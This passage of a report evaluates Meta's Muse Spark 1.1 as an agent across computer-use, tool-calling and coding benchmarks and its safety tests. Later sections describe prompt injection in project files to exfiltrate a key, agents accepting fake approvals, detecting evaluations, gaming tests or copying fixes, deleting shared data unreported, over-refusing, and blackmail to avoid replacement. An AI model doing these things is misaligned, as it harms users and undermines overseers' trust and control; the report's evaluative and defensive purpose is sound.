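|---|---|---|
| Code only | 35.73% | 1.14 |
| Clicking only | 50.68% | 11.20 |
| Both | 60.76% | 10.15 |

The success rates are more informative than the step counts, because a whole script can count as one step and the code-only average covers only successes, which were probably the tasks easiest to script. Having both methods helped most with office software, where the success rate rose to 64.80%, from 40.88% with code alone and 43.50% with clicking alone. Spreadsheet work often suits a mixture, since a script can calculate a column and the agent can format a chart on the screen.

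CoAct-1 used a strong reasoning model to choose the method and separate models to carry it out. Muse Spark 1.1 has to do both, and a model given a code tool won't necessarily use it well. In *OS-Helix*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added a code tool to three models trained mainly for other work. One model's success rate fell from about 34% to 32%, another's stayed at about 46.5%, and the third's rose from 39.2% to 42.8%.

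They then trained the second model on general training data and about 31,000 examples from successful runs in which a stronger model had both methods. Its success rate rose to 62.75%. Without the code tool, the trained model still completed 52.13% of the tasks, so code access accounted for roughly ten points. Much of the remaining gain came from getting better at operating the screen.

Further training with reinforcement learning initially made the model worse. Its share of code actions rose from 27.9% to 40.0%, and its success rate fell to 60.47%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the length of scripts. The standard training method averages over tokens, so a long script counts far more than a click. If an attempt contains one script of 300 tokens and three clicks of 20 tokens each, the script makes up 83% of the average. Yang and colleagues instead averaged within each action and then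 across actions, which reduces the script's share to 25%. With this change, the model used code for 26.1% of its actions and completed 66.44% of the tasks.

These experiments make Meta's claim plausible, because they show that training can teach a model to coordinate code and clicks. They also show that such training can make a model use scripts too often. Meta hasn't published the share of actions for which Muse Spark 1.1 uses code, so outsiders can't tell whether it has this problem.

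There may be no single best mix of commands and mouse actions. Qwen-UI-Agent used commands for 40.7% of its actions on the shorter OSWorld tasks and 55.1% on the longer ones, which include more work with files and data. Wang and colleagues found large differences between models given the same choices. Besides code and the mouse, their interface offers the accessibility information that programs provide for screen readers, which lets an agent select a button by name instead of by position. Among calls that used either the mouse and screenshots or the accessibility information, GPT-5.4 used the accessibility information for 80%, while Claude Opus 5.5 used the mouse and screenshots for 94%. Both models scored higher with this interface than with a competing one that also offered all three methods.

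In another experiment, GPT-5.4 did about as well without the mouse and screenshots (66.1%) as with them (65.6%), though it needed about 12% more steps. Without the accessibility information, it scored 62.8%. Clicking by position may therefore be less necessary than it seems, at least in programs whose accessibility information describes the buttons properly.

Screenshots are still useful for checking. In one task, an early version of Qwen-UI-Agent used code to add a chart to a file, ran a script that confirmed the file contained one chart, and finished, but the chart was empty. After more reinforcement learning, the model opened the file, saw the problem and fixed it. The share of its runs in which it changed something with a command and then looked at the result on the screen rose from 40.2% to 52.4%. For the photos, a script can confirm that there are still 40 files, but opening a few would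 be a better way to spot wrong dates.

Scripts can also help when the screen changes too fast for the model. Qwen-UI-Agent had to play a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. The obstacles moved before the model could finish processing a screenshot, so it wrote a program that monitored the screen and pressed the jump key, then corrected the program after watching it fail. The final version survived for 60 seconds and made 50 jumps. A similar program might catch the drifting pop-ups that agents failed to catch on OSWorld 2.0.

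### Calling an application's own tools

A tool call is often simpler than a script or a click. If the online album has a renaming tool, the agent can request a list of photos with their dates, then make one call per photo. That takes n + 1 steps for n photos, which is fewer than clicking even for a single photo and fewer than the 12-step script for up to ten. The agent doesn't have to write code or find buttons, and the tool reports whether each call succeeded. For 40 photos, the best solution might be a script that calls the tool 40 times.

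This works only if the tool exists and does what the task requires. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared clicking with ready-made application commands on 440 tasks in 18 programs. One task, renaming three tracks in the audio editor Audacity, was like the photo job. The command agents couldn't write their own code to get around a missing command. The best clicking agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command agent 48.2%.

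The main problem was the commands themselves, which could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the graders checked. When Zhou and colleagues added the missing commands, the best command agent's success rate rose to 69.3%. This is an upper estimate, because they used the graders' requirements to decide what to add. In a sample of 80 failed command runs, 93.8% failed mainly because a command was missing or didn't work as documented. Clicking agents more often did things in the wrong order, skipped a confirmation or stopped too early.

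Some commands also require details that a graphical program fills in by itself. When a person renames a photo, a file manager usually keeps the ".jpg" ending, but a tool might require the full name with the ending. If the agent leaves it out, the tool may report success and the photo may no longer open normally. For some phone tasks, *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) therefore tells agents to check the result on the screen rather than rely only on a tool's success message.

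Meta's evaluation report includes two benchmarks for this kind of work. One of them, Toolathlon-Verified, has 108 long tasks that involve about 600 tools and 32 applications, including email, spreadsheets and GitHub. A program written for each task checks the outcome. With so many tools, much of the difficulty is finding the right ones and using them in the right order. Meta ran Muse Spark 1.1 in the benchmark's official harness but shows the score only in a chart.

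MCP Atlas has 1,000 tasks, with 220 tools from 36 real MCP servers. It grades the agent's final answer against a list of facts the answer should contain. Muse Spark 1.1 passed 88.1% of the tasks, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash (83.6%) and Claude Fable 5 (83.3%). Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, supplied the result, so it is stronger evidence than a score from Meta's own tests. It suggests that Muse Spark 1.1 was among the best models at calling tools in July. But because the benchmark grades answers, it is weaker evidence about jobs like the photos, where the agent has to change something without damaging it.

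AutomationBench, which Meta added to its published results for later models, covers complete business workflows. After a customer pays an invoice, for example, the agent might have to update the customer's record, send a receipt and notify the sales team. Meta doesn't explain the tasks or the grading, and gives no score for Muse Spark 1.1. The scores below are from September, except for Muse Spark 1.1's result on JobBench. JobBench has 65 tasks from 35 white-collar occupations, and Meta lists it under professional tool use.

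| Benchmark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench | 54.7 | 61.6 | 64.9 | 45.4 | 65.7 |
| AutomationBench | not given | 38.2 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 50.3 |

Muse Spark 1.2 scored lower than 1.3 on both benchmarks, and 1.1 scored lower still on JobBench, so 1.1 would probably have scored below 40 on AutomationBench. Even Claude Opus 5 scored only about 50, which suggests that a model can be very good at calling tools and still have trouble completing a whole business process.

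## Running long coding tasks with a test to check against

A programming agent can often run a test that shows within seconds whether a change works, whereas an agent that processes a paid invoice may have no easy way to tell whether it did everything right. De Paola and colleagues build their main coding recipe around such tests, and advise developers to give the agent "an objective check and let it run".

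### One failing test

In the recipe with five planted bugs, a single command starts Muse Spark 1.1 in OpenCode. For the page-numbering bug, the command includes instructions to fix the code and then run the test with pytest, a common Python testing tool.

That command sets up the whole job. The goal is a passing test, which is more precise than "fix the page numbers". The workspace is the project's folder, and the tools read files, edit them and run commands. Pytest checks the result, and the agent can stop once the test passes. The command doesn't limit the number of turns, so a developer should add a limit in case the agent never finds the bug.

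De Paola and colleagues report an average of 7.6 turns without listing them. For this bug, a run might go like this:

| Turn | Action | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the test | Page two should start with item 11 |
| 2 | Read the function | One line calculates where each page starts |
| 3 | Run the test | It expected 11 and got 12 |
| 4 | Edit the line | The file has changed |
| 5 | Run the test again | It passes |
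| 6 | Run the project's other tests | Nothing else has broken |
| 7 | Report the fix, with no tool call | The run ends |

If 7.6 turns is the average per bug, the five bugs took about 38 turns in total. Fixing all five is a good result, but five bugs are a small sample. An agent that fixes 80% of such bugs would fix all five about a third of the time.

### 48 commands in a container

Another recipe uses a bug from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks based on real software projects. VentureBeat explains that the makers of such benchmarks take a bug fix or new feature from a project's history and roll the code back to just before that change.

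Muse Spark 1.1 had only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for writing files. These were enough because shell commands can also list folders, search code and start tests. The model chose all 48 commands itself and fixed the bug. It also searched the project's Git history for the change that introduced the bug. An experienced programmer might do the same, because the older version shows how the code looked when it worked, and the note attached to the change may explain why someone made it.

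The model worked in a Docker container, an isolated environment that the developer can delete afterwards. If one of its commands had wiped the wrong folder, the developer's own files would have been safe. However, a container doesn't necessarily cut the agent off from the internet. E2B, which offers ready-made sandboxes for Muse Code, warns that these sandboxes can reach the open internet by default. If the bug came from a public project, an agent could look up the published fix.

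### Screenshots as a check

A program can pass its tests and still look broken. In one of Meta's launch demonstrations, Muse Spark 1.1 builds a chat web app in OpenCode, takes automated screenshots to find problems a user would see, traces them to the code, fixes them and checks the fixes. If the page's footer covered the Send button, for example, a test that sends a message directly through the code would still pass, but a screenshot would clearly show that a person couldn't click the button.

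De Paola and colleagues describe two similar recipes. In one, the agent writes a page, opens it in a browser and corrects any problems it sees. In the other, the developer supplies a screenshot of an error, and the agent works out which component caused it before opening any file. The agent fixes an overlapping footer this way and finds the same mistake in a second place in the code.

Screenshots are a weaker check than pytest because the model has to judge its own work. If it overlooks the covered button, it will probably finish and report success. Some faults don't appear in a screenshot, such as a message that shows up on the sender's screen but never reaches the other person. A test with two simulated users would catch that. As with the dinner party, Meta doesn't say how many attempts the demonstration took.

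### Plans, goals and reasoning effort

Meta says Muse Spark 1.1 supports planning mode and goal conditioning, two common features of coding harnesses, but publishes no separate test of either.

In planning mode, an agent typically reads the code and proposes a series of steps, but changes nothing until the user approves them. This is most useful when an early mistake would be hard to undo. For example, the plan for the chat app might have the agent store messages only in the user's browser, where they won't be available on another device. The user can fix this by correcting one line of the plan, which is much easier than rewriting 20 files later.

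Goal conditioning keeps an agent working toward a stated objective throughout the run. After 60 commands, an agent may be tidying up old code instead of working on the failing test. A harness can repeat the goal in every request, or check whether it has been met each time the agent tries to stop, and send the agent back to work if the test still fails. The goal's wording matters, because the agent will also pursue a badly chosen goal for longer. Agentpedia, a guide for developers, makes a similar point about the long-running agents in Muse Code, which can "preserve a bad assumption for longer".

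Developers also have to choose the reasoning effort. In one recipe, the model works at xhigh effort from a file of standing instructions and a single prompt, and builds a complete 3D browser game in one pass, with no cycle of testing and fixing. Skipping that cycle may be fine for a small game, since the developer can play it for a minute and see what is wrong. For the page-numbering bug, lower effort is probably enough, because a wrong guess adds only another turn or two.

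A higher effort setting can substantially improve a model's results on harder jobs. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a list of published scores on a benchmark of long programming tasks, shows an Anthropic model scoring 57.7% at low effort and 68.8% at maximum.

### Passing the test without fixing the bug

A visible test gives the agent precise feedback, such as "expected 11, got 12", and spares the developer from inspecting every failed attempt. But passing the test can be easier than meeting the real goal. The agent could add a special rule that page two starts with item 11, which would pass the test but leave page three wrong. It could also change the expected answer in the test to 12.

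Even a modest number of false passes matters. Suppose an agent fixes 53% of bugs, and a quarter of its failed attempts pass the visible test anyway. Then about 65% of attempts pass, and about 18% of those that pass don't fix the bug.

AI Engineer (2026), which runs conferences for developers, describes another shortcut, in which an agent finds the official fix in the project's history and copies it. This can be hard to tell from real engineering by the final test result alone. Muse Spark 1.1's search in the container was legitimate if it looked only for the change that caused the bug, but the same Git commands could have turned up the fix. De Paola and colleagues don't say whether they removed later changes from the history. A developer who wants to measure an agent's ability should remove them before the run.

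Tests can also reject correct code. A test based on one fix may require that fix's private helper functions, so a different working solution fails. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, found a 32% error rate in the most widely cited coding benchmark.

One remedy is for the developer to hide some tests from the agent. The agent could work with the page-two test while the developer holds back tests for page three, the last page and an empty list. A special rule for page two would then fail the hidden tests.

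### DeepSWE v1.1

The agent can't see any of DeepSWE's grading tests. The benchmark has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Epoch AI notes that Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the real projects, so the agent can't copy an official fix from their history.

The agent works without internet access and saves its changes when it finishes. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the grading program then applies those changes to a clean copy of the project in a separate container and runs tests that accept any solution that behaves correctly, however the code is written. Any tampering by the agent in its own container doesn't affect the clean one.

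Meta ran Muse Spark 1.1 itself, with five attempts per task. It used its own version of mini-swe-agent, a simple harness in which the model can only run shell commands. The public leaderboard uses the original harness and four attempts per task. The model's 53.0% in Meta's August charts means that about 300 of 565 attempts succeeded.

The June scores below come from *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026), a copy of the public leaderboard. The October, November and GPT-6 Astra scores come from LLM Reference.

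| Model | Score | Date | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 53.0% | August | Meta |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | June | Datacurve |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70% | June | Datacurve |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.0% | September | listed by Meta |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | September | Meta |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | September | Datacurve |
| Muse Wonder Full | 79.0% | October | Meta |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | October | Google DeepMind |
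| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | November | Anthropic |

Muse Spark 1.1 scored well behind the leading models of its time. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 14 points, more than the leaderboard's margin of error for GPT-5.5's score (±6 points). The order of the newest models is much less certain because their scores are close together and several companies ran their own tests.

An average over five attempts also doesn't show how consistent the model is. A score of 53% could mean that it solves the same 60 tasks every time and never solves the rest. It could also mean that it has a 53% chance on every task, so that it would solve about 98% of them at least once in five attempts but only 4% all five times. Retrying would help a lot, but only in the second case. The model is probably somewhere between the two. Epoch AI's data for the public leaderboard include the share of tasks solved at least once in four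 attempts, which would help settle this for the models listed there.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1 and VibeCodeBench v1.1

Meta also ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 itself, allowing five attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks and providing only a shell as a tool. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 76.2%. On Meta's September list, Claude Opus 5 scored 86.7%, and Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 88.8%. Tenten, a site for developers, points out that Muse Spark 1.3's result came from Meta's internal testing framework, so it isn't an official leaderboard entry.

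In *Notes on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1*, Osmani relays some developers' concern that Meta may have raised the limits on computing resources for the July result while reporting the score under the benchmark's standard name. More memory could help an agent finish a job that would otherwise crash, such as compiling a large program. Osmani calls the concern a community observation and asks Meta to publish its settings. Meta's evaluation report gives a cap of 6 processor cores and 8 GB of memory, but doesn't state how this compares with the benchmark's normal limits or whether any difference affected the score.

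In VibeCodeBench, a model has to build a complete web app from a written specification. Tran, Nashold and colleagues describe 100 such specifications in *Vibe Code Bench*. A separate agent opens each finished app in a browser and tries to use it as a person would, taking more than 10,000 small steps across the benchmark. For a chat app, it might create an account, send a message and check that the message appears. This is closer to what users care about than a test of one function, but a mistake by the browser agent could affect the grade.

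The best model in the paper completed 58% of the work. In *Vibe Code Bench*, a blog post about the results, Ciprian attributes the gap between models more to whether a model tests its own app than to raw coding ability. The self-testing that Meta shows in its chat app demonstration may therefore matter a lot.

Meta took Muse Spark 1.1's Vibe Code Bench score from Vals AI, the company that runs the benchmark, and shows it only in a chart. Vals AI (2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.1's gain over the first Muse Spark was larger on this benchmark than on any of the company's others. The benchmark has since moved to version 1.1.1. On 3 December, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 83.52%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 (80.88%) and Gemini 4 Neon (80.23%). Claude Fable 5.2 used about 35 million tokens per app, which cost $22.13.

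Meta's July report also includes SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 tasks. Scale AI ran Muse Spark 1.1 on it, but the rival models' scores are the ones their developers published, so the comparison mixes results from different testers.

### How much the harness adds

The harness can account for much of an apparent improvement. According to Tenten, Meta's August comparison ran Muse Spark 1.1 in mini-swe-agent and Muse Spark 1.2 in Muse Code, at least on Terminal-Bench. In September, Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 in mini-swe-agent for DeepSWE.

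Meta probably ran version 1.2 in mini-swe-agent as well this time, which would explain why its score dropped to 55.0%. If so, version 1.2 scored only 2.0 points higher than Muse Spark 1.1 in the same kind of harness, and the other 4.3 points in August came from Muse Code. eesel AI's *Meta Muse Code review* likewise concludes that only a third of the improvement remains when the harness is the same.

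### Cost, speed and developers' experience

Outside tests support Meta's claim that the model is cheap to run. In July, Vals AI ranked it 14th on the Vals Index, which combines several of the company's benchmarks. It scored 54.75%, compared with 57.41% for GPT-5.5, and cost $1.25 per test, the fourth-lowest among the top 20 models. On Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, it scored 71.3 at about $1.40 per task, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, just below GPT-5.6 Luna (71.4) and slightly above Gemini 3.5 Flash (70.1).

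On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged $7.23 per task in June and Claude Fable 5 averaged $21.63. They took a similar number of steps (82 and 88), but Claude Fable 5 generated 119,000 output tokens per task, compared with 46,000 for GPT-5.5. This copy of the leaderboard predates Muse Spark 1.1, so it doesn't show how that model's cost compares.

The two outside assessments seem to conflict on speed. Muse Spark 1.1 averaged about 14 minutes per test on the Vals Index, two to four times as fast as the top three models. DeepLearning.AI says it took more time per task than the other coding agents on Artificial Analysis' index. Both can be true, since the tasks differ and the top three models on the Vals Index may be unusually slow. A developer who wants quick fixes should time the model on their own project, because 119 tokens per second won't help much if the model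 generates far more tokens than it needs.

There are few well-documented accounts of everyday use. The chief executive of Cline, which makes a coding agent, praises the model's tool use and price, but the quote appears in Meta's announcement and his company had early access. Osmani says he is using the model for cost-sensitive agent work but doesn't describe any particular jobs. He also mentions "8B variants", which don't appear in Meta's launch post, so his note is weak evidence about how the model performs.

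A Hacker News user quoted by eesel AI found the next version useless in OpenCode because it got stuck searching files and couldn't finish a simple task. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but getting stuck is a serious fault in a model for long jobs. Willison, commenting on the same version, considers "long-sequence agentic tool calling" the most important characteristic of any current model.

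### Running a benchmark on itself

In another launch demonstration, Muse Spark 1.1 runs part of DeepSWE on itself at several levels of reasoning effort and builds a dashboard of the results. Meta doesn't give the number of tasks or the results.

Most of the tools for such a job already exist. Datacurve's Pier program runs the tests in isolated containers and supports OpenCode. One setting picks a random subset of tasks, and a fixed seed ensures that every effort level gets the same ones. After each attempt, the grading program saves the score and any error messages to files. The agent has to install the software, start the runs, wait for them to finish, collect the scores and draw the charts.

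Datacurve's tests determine whether each attempt passes, so the model doesn't grade itself. But the agent in charge may have access to Datacurve's task folders, which contain the hidden tests and a reference solution that the copies attempting the tasks must not see. If the agent gave the copies a hint from those files, the scores would be invalid.

The agent also has to classify failures correctly. On the public leaderboard, an attempt that runs out of time counts as a failure, while one that ends because of a fault in the testing system doesn't count. Suppose the model passes five of ten attempts and runs out of time on two others. Its score should be 50%, but if the agent wrongly attributes those two timeouts to a fault in the testing system, the score becomes 5 out of 8, or 63%. A person can catch this error by comparing the dashboard with the saved files.

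A small subset can also produce a misleading chart. With ten tasks and one attempt at each, a single task changes the score by 10 points, nearly the whole difference between low and maximum effort for the Anthropic model on LLM Reference's list. Running all 113 tasks five times at three effort levels would take 1,695 attempts. At the $1.40 per task that Artificial Analysis measured on other coding work, that would cost about $2,400, compared with $42 for the ten-task version. A good evaluator would decide which version the question requires and show the result's uncertainty on the dashboard.

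The demonstration is reasonable evidence that Muse Spark 1.1 can take over the routine work of running an evaluation, and Meta says its researchers already use the model to automate parts of model development and evaluation. Designing a new benchmark is a different job that includes writing fair tasks and noticing when a test rejects a correct solution. Datacurve had already done both here. On AIRS-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that Meta used in its safety evaluation, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 77.0, the lowest of the four models with a listed score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.0, Claude Opus 4.8 84.0 and GPT-5.5 86.0.

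## Stopping to ask, and resisting instructions planted in files

An agent working unattended should sometimes stop and ask. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that failed to do this in tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. The agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

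Meta built two benchmarks to test this kind of judgement in coding agents. SAVE-Bench (Safety-Aware Verbalization and Execution) tests whether an agent notices a danger in its workspace or its instructions and tells the user. SWE-PI tests whether an agent obeys hostile instructions planted in its files.

### Noticing a hazard and telling the user

In every SAVE-Bench case, either the workspace holds something dangerous that the user doesn't know about, or the user's instructions are vague or reckless, or both are true. The cases cover 16 categories, including leaks of personal data, destructive actions and unauthorised payments.

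Suppose a bakery owner asks an agent to publish her website's code, and the folder also contains a list of customers' home addresses. Before publishing anything, a careful agent would tell her about the list and ask whether to leave it out.

In 107 of the cases, the agent gets a single message from the user and can then take any number of steps. It can end with a warning, but nobody replies. Meta built the other 23 cases with Scale AI by adapting tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. In these, a second model plays the user and can answer the agent's questions.

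When the agent finishes, a language model reads the record of the run and gives the agent two scores from 0 to 5, one for avoiding harmful actions and one for telling the user about every hidden risk and explaining it. Warnings that appear only in the agent's reasoning don't count, because users of a coding agent rarely read it.

safety score = (mark for avoiding harm + mark for telling the user) ÷ 10

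For the bakery, the marks might look like this:

| What the agent does | Avoiding harm | Telling the user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything and says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Publishes everything, then mentions the addresses | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Leaves out the addresses without saying so | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Asks about the addresses before publishing | 5 | 5 | 100% |

A score of 50% can therefore mean a serious privacy breach or no harm at all. Meta ran all four models in OpenCode, and they got these average scores:

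| Cases | Muse Spark 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 single-turn | 90.7% | 85.9% | 32.2% | 17.8% |
| 23 multi-turn | 35.3% | 26.3% | 18.4% | 10.2% |

The confidence intervals for Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 overlap in both rows, so the results don't establish that either model is better. Muse Spark 1.1's lead over GPT-5.5 on the single-turn cases is far too large to be due to chance. Meta is still developing the multi-turn set, which is so small that one case can change a score by more than four points.

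Muse Spark 1.1's 35.3% is the best multi-turn score, but it is still poor. An agent that did nothing and said nothing would presumably get full marks for avoiding harm, and so score 50%. Muse Spark 1.1 averaged at most about 3.5 out of 5 for avoiding harm, and less if it got any points for warning the user. Meta doesn't explain the drop from the single-turn cases. The multi-turn cases come from large software projects, where a hazard may be easier to overlook, but they also differ from the single-turn cases in other ways.

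Most failures occurred because the models missed the hazard. Muse Spark 1.1 flagged the hazard in 90% of runs, while the weakest model did so in only 14%. After recognising a risk, Muse Spark 1.1 held back from the harmful action 98% of the time, compared with 87% to 100% for the other models. If these rates cover the 321 runs Meta mentions, three for each single-turn case, Muse Spark 1.1 missed the hazard about 32 times and recognised it but went ahead about six times. A developer would therefore probably gain more from giving the agent a specific check, such as "look for personal data before you publish", than from telling it to be careful.

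Every case in SAVE-Bench contains a hazard, so an agent could score very well by raising the alarm on every job, even though this would make it tiresome to work with. AgentHarm Verified gives some indication of needless caution because it includes harmless requests. Muse Spark 1.1 refused 16.5% of them, compared with 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures only cover refusals, and Meta gives no figure for how often the model interrupts a job with an unnecessary question.

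### A bug that revealed the test

A model may behave more carefully when it suspects a test. In the first SAVE-Bench runs, agents showed signs of suspecting one in about 30% of cases. Meta traced the problem to a bug in the sandbox that left a stray command in the prompts. Agents flagged the command as suspicious and read the script behind it, which revealed details of the evaluation and the names of the models. Some tried to figure out how the grading worked.

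SAVE-Bench should reward agents for flagging a suspicious command, but the bug let them discover the test by doing so. Meta fixed it, then added automatic checks and another model that looks for signs in each agent's actions and reasoning that it knows it is being tested. After the fix, Muse Spark 1.1 expressed suspicion of a test in 6 of 321 runs, or about 2%. That makes the 90.7% figure more believable, although a model can suspect a test without saying so.

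### Accepting a false approval

Asking for permission does little good if the agent accepts it from the wrong source. Meta also had a model from each of two other companies pressure Muse Spark 1.1 to break its behavioural principles. Each model made three attempts at every scenario, with 10 to 12 turns per attempt, and Meta judged each scenario by the worst of the six results.

The violation rate was 19.5% overall and highest, at 32.4%, for the principle of being faithful to what users want. Failures on that principle included taking irreversible actions after someone had supposedly confirmed them. In most of the serious cases, Muse Spark 1.1 refused repeatedly and named the correct principle, then gave in late in the conversation, typically after accepting an approval that was fake or that it couldn't verify. It often limited the damage, for instance by copying data to an archive before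 deleting it.

These rates would be much lower in ordinary use, where nobody pressures the model for 12 turns, but the pattern still matters for unattended work. If the bakery's agent asks about publishing the addresses and then reads in a file that the owner has approved it, the agent should keep waiting for the owner. A harness can enforce this by accepting approval only when the user presses a button.

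### Hostile text in a software project

Planting a false approval in a file is one form of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads while working. Coding agents are particularly exposed because developers often work with code and documentation that strangers wrote.

In SWE-PI, the user's request is harmless, but the workspace contains a dummy secret key. An attacking program tries to make the agent send the key to someone outside. It can put any text into files the agent is likely to read and can revise the text after a failed attempt.

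Meta reports the results as pass@k, the share of targets on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Here an attempt succeeds when the attacker gets what it wants, so a lower pass@k is better, unlike in a test of ability.

The simple version gives the agent only a shell and uses 21 short coding tasks written for the test, which Meta combined with different hiding places and exit routes to make 294 pairs. The realistic version uses 50 bug fixes from well-known Python projects, and the agent works in OpenCode with its usual tools. The table also includes two broader tests of prompt injection.

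| Test | Attempts | Muse Spark 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-PI, simple | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| | 5 | 0% | 0% | 2.8% | 20.6% |
| SWE-PI, realistic | 1 | 24.2% | 1.5% | 51.5% | 91.9% |
| | 5 | 68.2% | 8.3% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| AgentDojo | 1 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| | 5 | 2.5% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 9.8% |
| Gray Swan's test | 1 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
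| | 100 | 23.8% | 9.6% | 30.8% | 45.5% |

The jump from 24.2% to 68.2% is roughly what repetition alone would produce. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate within five attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.242)⁵ ≈ 0.75, or 75%

The measured rate is slightly lower, probably because some tasks are harder to attack than others.

A single attempt can also reach many people. If 100 developers ran Muse Spark 1.1 on a public project containing hostile text, about 24 would lose a key under the conditions of this test. An attacker with API access could also refine the text against the same model before publishing it, so the rate for five attempts may be more realistic.

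Meta changed the tasks, the harness and the available tools all at once, so the results don't show why the realistic projects were so much harder. Their hostile text was in project documentation, but the simple version also used documentation as one of its hiding places, and no attack on Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded there. The length of the work may matter more. An agent fixing a real bug reads many files and follows many legitimate instructions, such as how to run the tests or report a change, so a hostile instruction is harder to pick out. The agent also had more tools in the realistic projects.

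Claude Opus 4.8 was much harder to attack, and it also completed more of the users' tasks while under attack, 52.8% compared with 40.4% for Muse Spark 1.1. Meta acknowledges that prompt injection through documentation "remains an open problem for coding agents".

AgentDojo tests whether attackers can make an agent misuse its tools, for example by transferring money without permission. Meta ran 949 test cases, each pairing a harmless task with a malicious goal. Muse Spark 1.1 did about as well as the best models and far better than the first Muse Spark, against which 33.8% of attacks succeeded within five attempts. This result alone does not show that the problem is almost solved.

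Gray Swan ran the last test itself, before the launch, using a private collection of strong attacks, so this is the most independent of these results. Muse Spark 1.1 came second to Claude Opus 4.8, though GPT-5.5 may have been at a disadvantage because it didn't run at its highest reasoning effort. A single attempt against Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded 0.3% of the time, but an attacker with 100 different attacks would succeed on almost a quarter of the targets.

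### Limiting the damage

Meta deliberately left out protective software in SWE-PI to measure the model's own resistance. For real projects, it recommends three kinds of control:

| Control | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | The agent gets only the tools its job requires | The job requires a tool that can also send data out |
| Workspace isolation | The agent works in a separate environment, away from other files and accounts | Someone puts a real key in that environment |
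| Egress filtering | The system blocks outgoing traffic except to approved addresses | The data goes to an approved address |

To fix the page-numbering bug, an agent needs to read and edit files and run tests. It doesn't need to send messages, and probably doesn't need the internet or a real key. Keeping secrets out of the workspace is the most dependable of these measures because the agent then has no keys to leak.

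If the controls stopped nine out of ten of the attacks that got past the model, the success rate for a single attempt would fall from 24.2% to about 2.4%, still slightly above the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 with no protection.

Meta took a similar approach with its personal agent, Muse, which launched on 8 September and can read a user's email and calendar. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that the engineers assumed the agent might be under attack at any time. The agent runs in an isolated part of its own cloud computer and never sees the user's real passwords or keys. All its contact with the outside world passes through a gatekeeper called Sentinel, which it can't override. Separate models check the main model's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection.

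Meta also offers up to $130,000 to anyone who reports a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Sheasha expects the agent to keep making mistakes, but fewer and less damaging ones. He gives no attack success rate for the complete system, so readers can't tell how much the extra layers help.

### From a subagent to the main agent

When several agents share a job, planted instructions can also reach the main agent through a subagent's report. In the earlier search for universities' minimum grades, for example, a subagent might open a page that contains such instructions. It may ignore them, obey them or copy them into its report. The main agent may trust that report more than a web page, and it may also have tools that the subagent lacks, such as access to the user's email.

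Running one model in every role could make this worse, since text that fools the subagent may well fool the main agent too. On the other hand, a report is much shorter than the pages behind it, so most planted text probably never gets that far. If a subagent passes on 5% of planted instructions and the main agent obeys 20% of those, only 1% get through. With ten subagents that each open a hostile page, the chance that at least one instruction gets through is almost 10%. (These rates are invented, because nobody seems to have measured the real ones.)

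No published test of Muse Spark appears to cover this route. Meta doesn't describe a team of agents in any of its prompt-injection tests, and its WideSearch test with subagents measures only the quality of the table and the waiting time. The gap matters more now that Meta's personal agent, according to Sheasha, launches "swarms of subagents".

A simple test would be to put a harmless instruction, such as one to include a particular word in the answer, on a page that only a subagent reads, and then look for that word in the main agent's answer. In the meantime, developers can reduce the risk by having subagents return only a number and a link for each university, which leaves little room for hidden instructions.

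### Good behaviour in an obvious test

Agentic Misalignment tests whether a model does something harmful on its own initiative, rather than because of an attacker as in SWE-PI. The model plays an agent that oversees email at a fictional company and learns that it will be replaced or that its goals are under threat. It can prevent this only through harmful acts, such as blackmail or corporate espionage, so the right choice is to let it happen.

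Muse Spark 1.1 took the harmful action in 1.1% of runs, down from 47.7% for the first Muse Spark. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 52.6% of runs.

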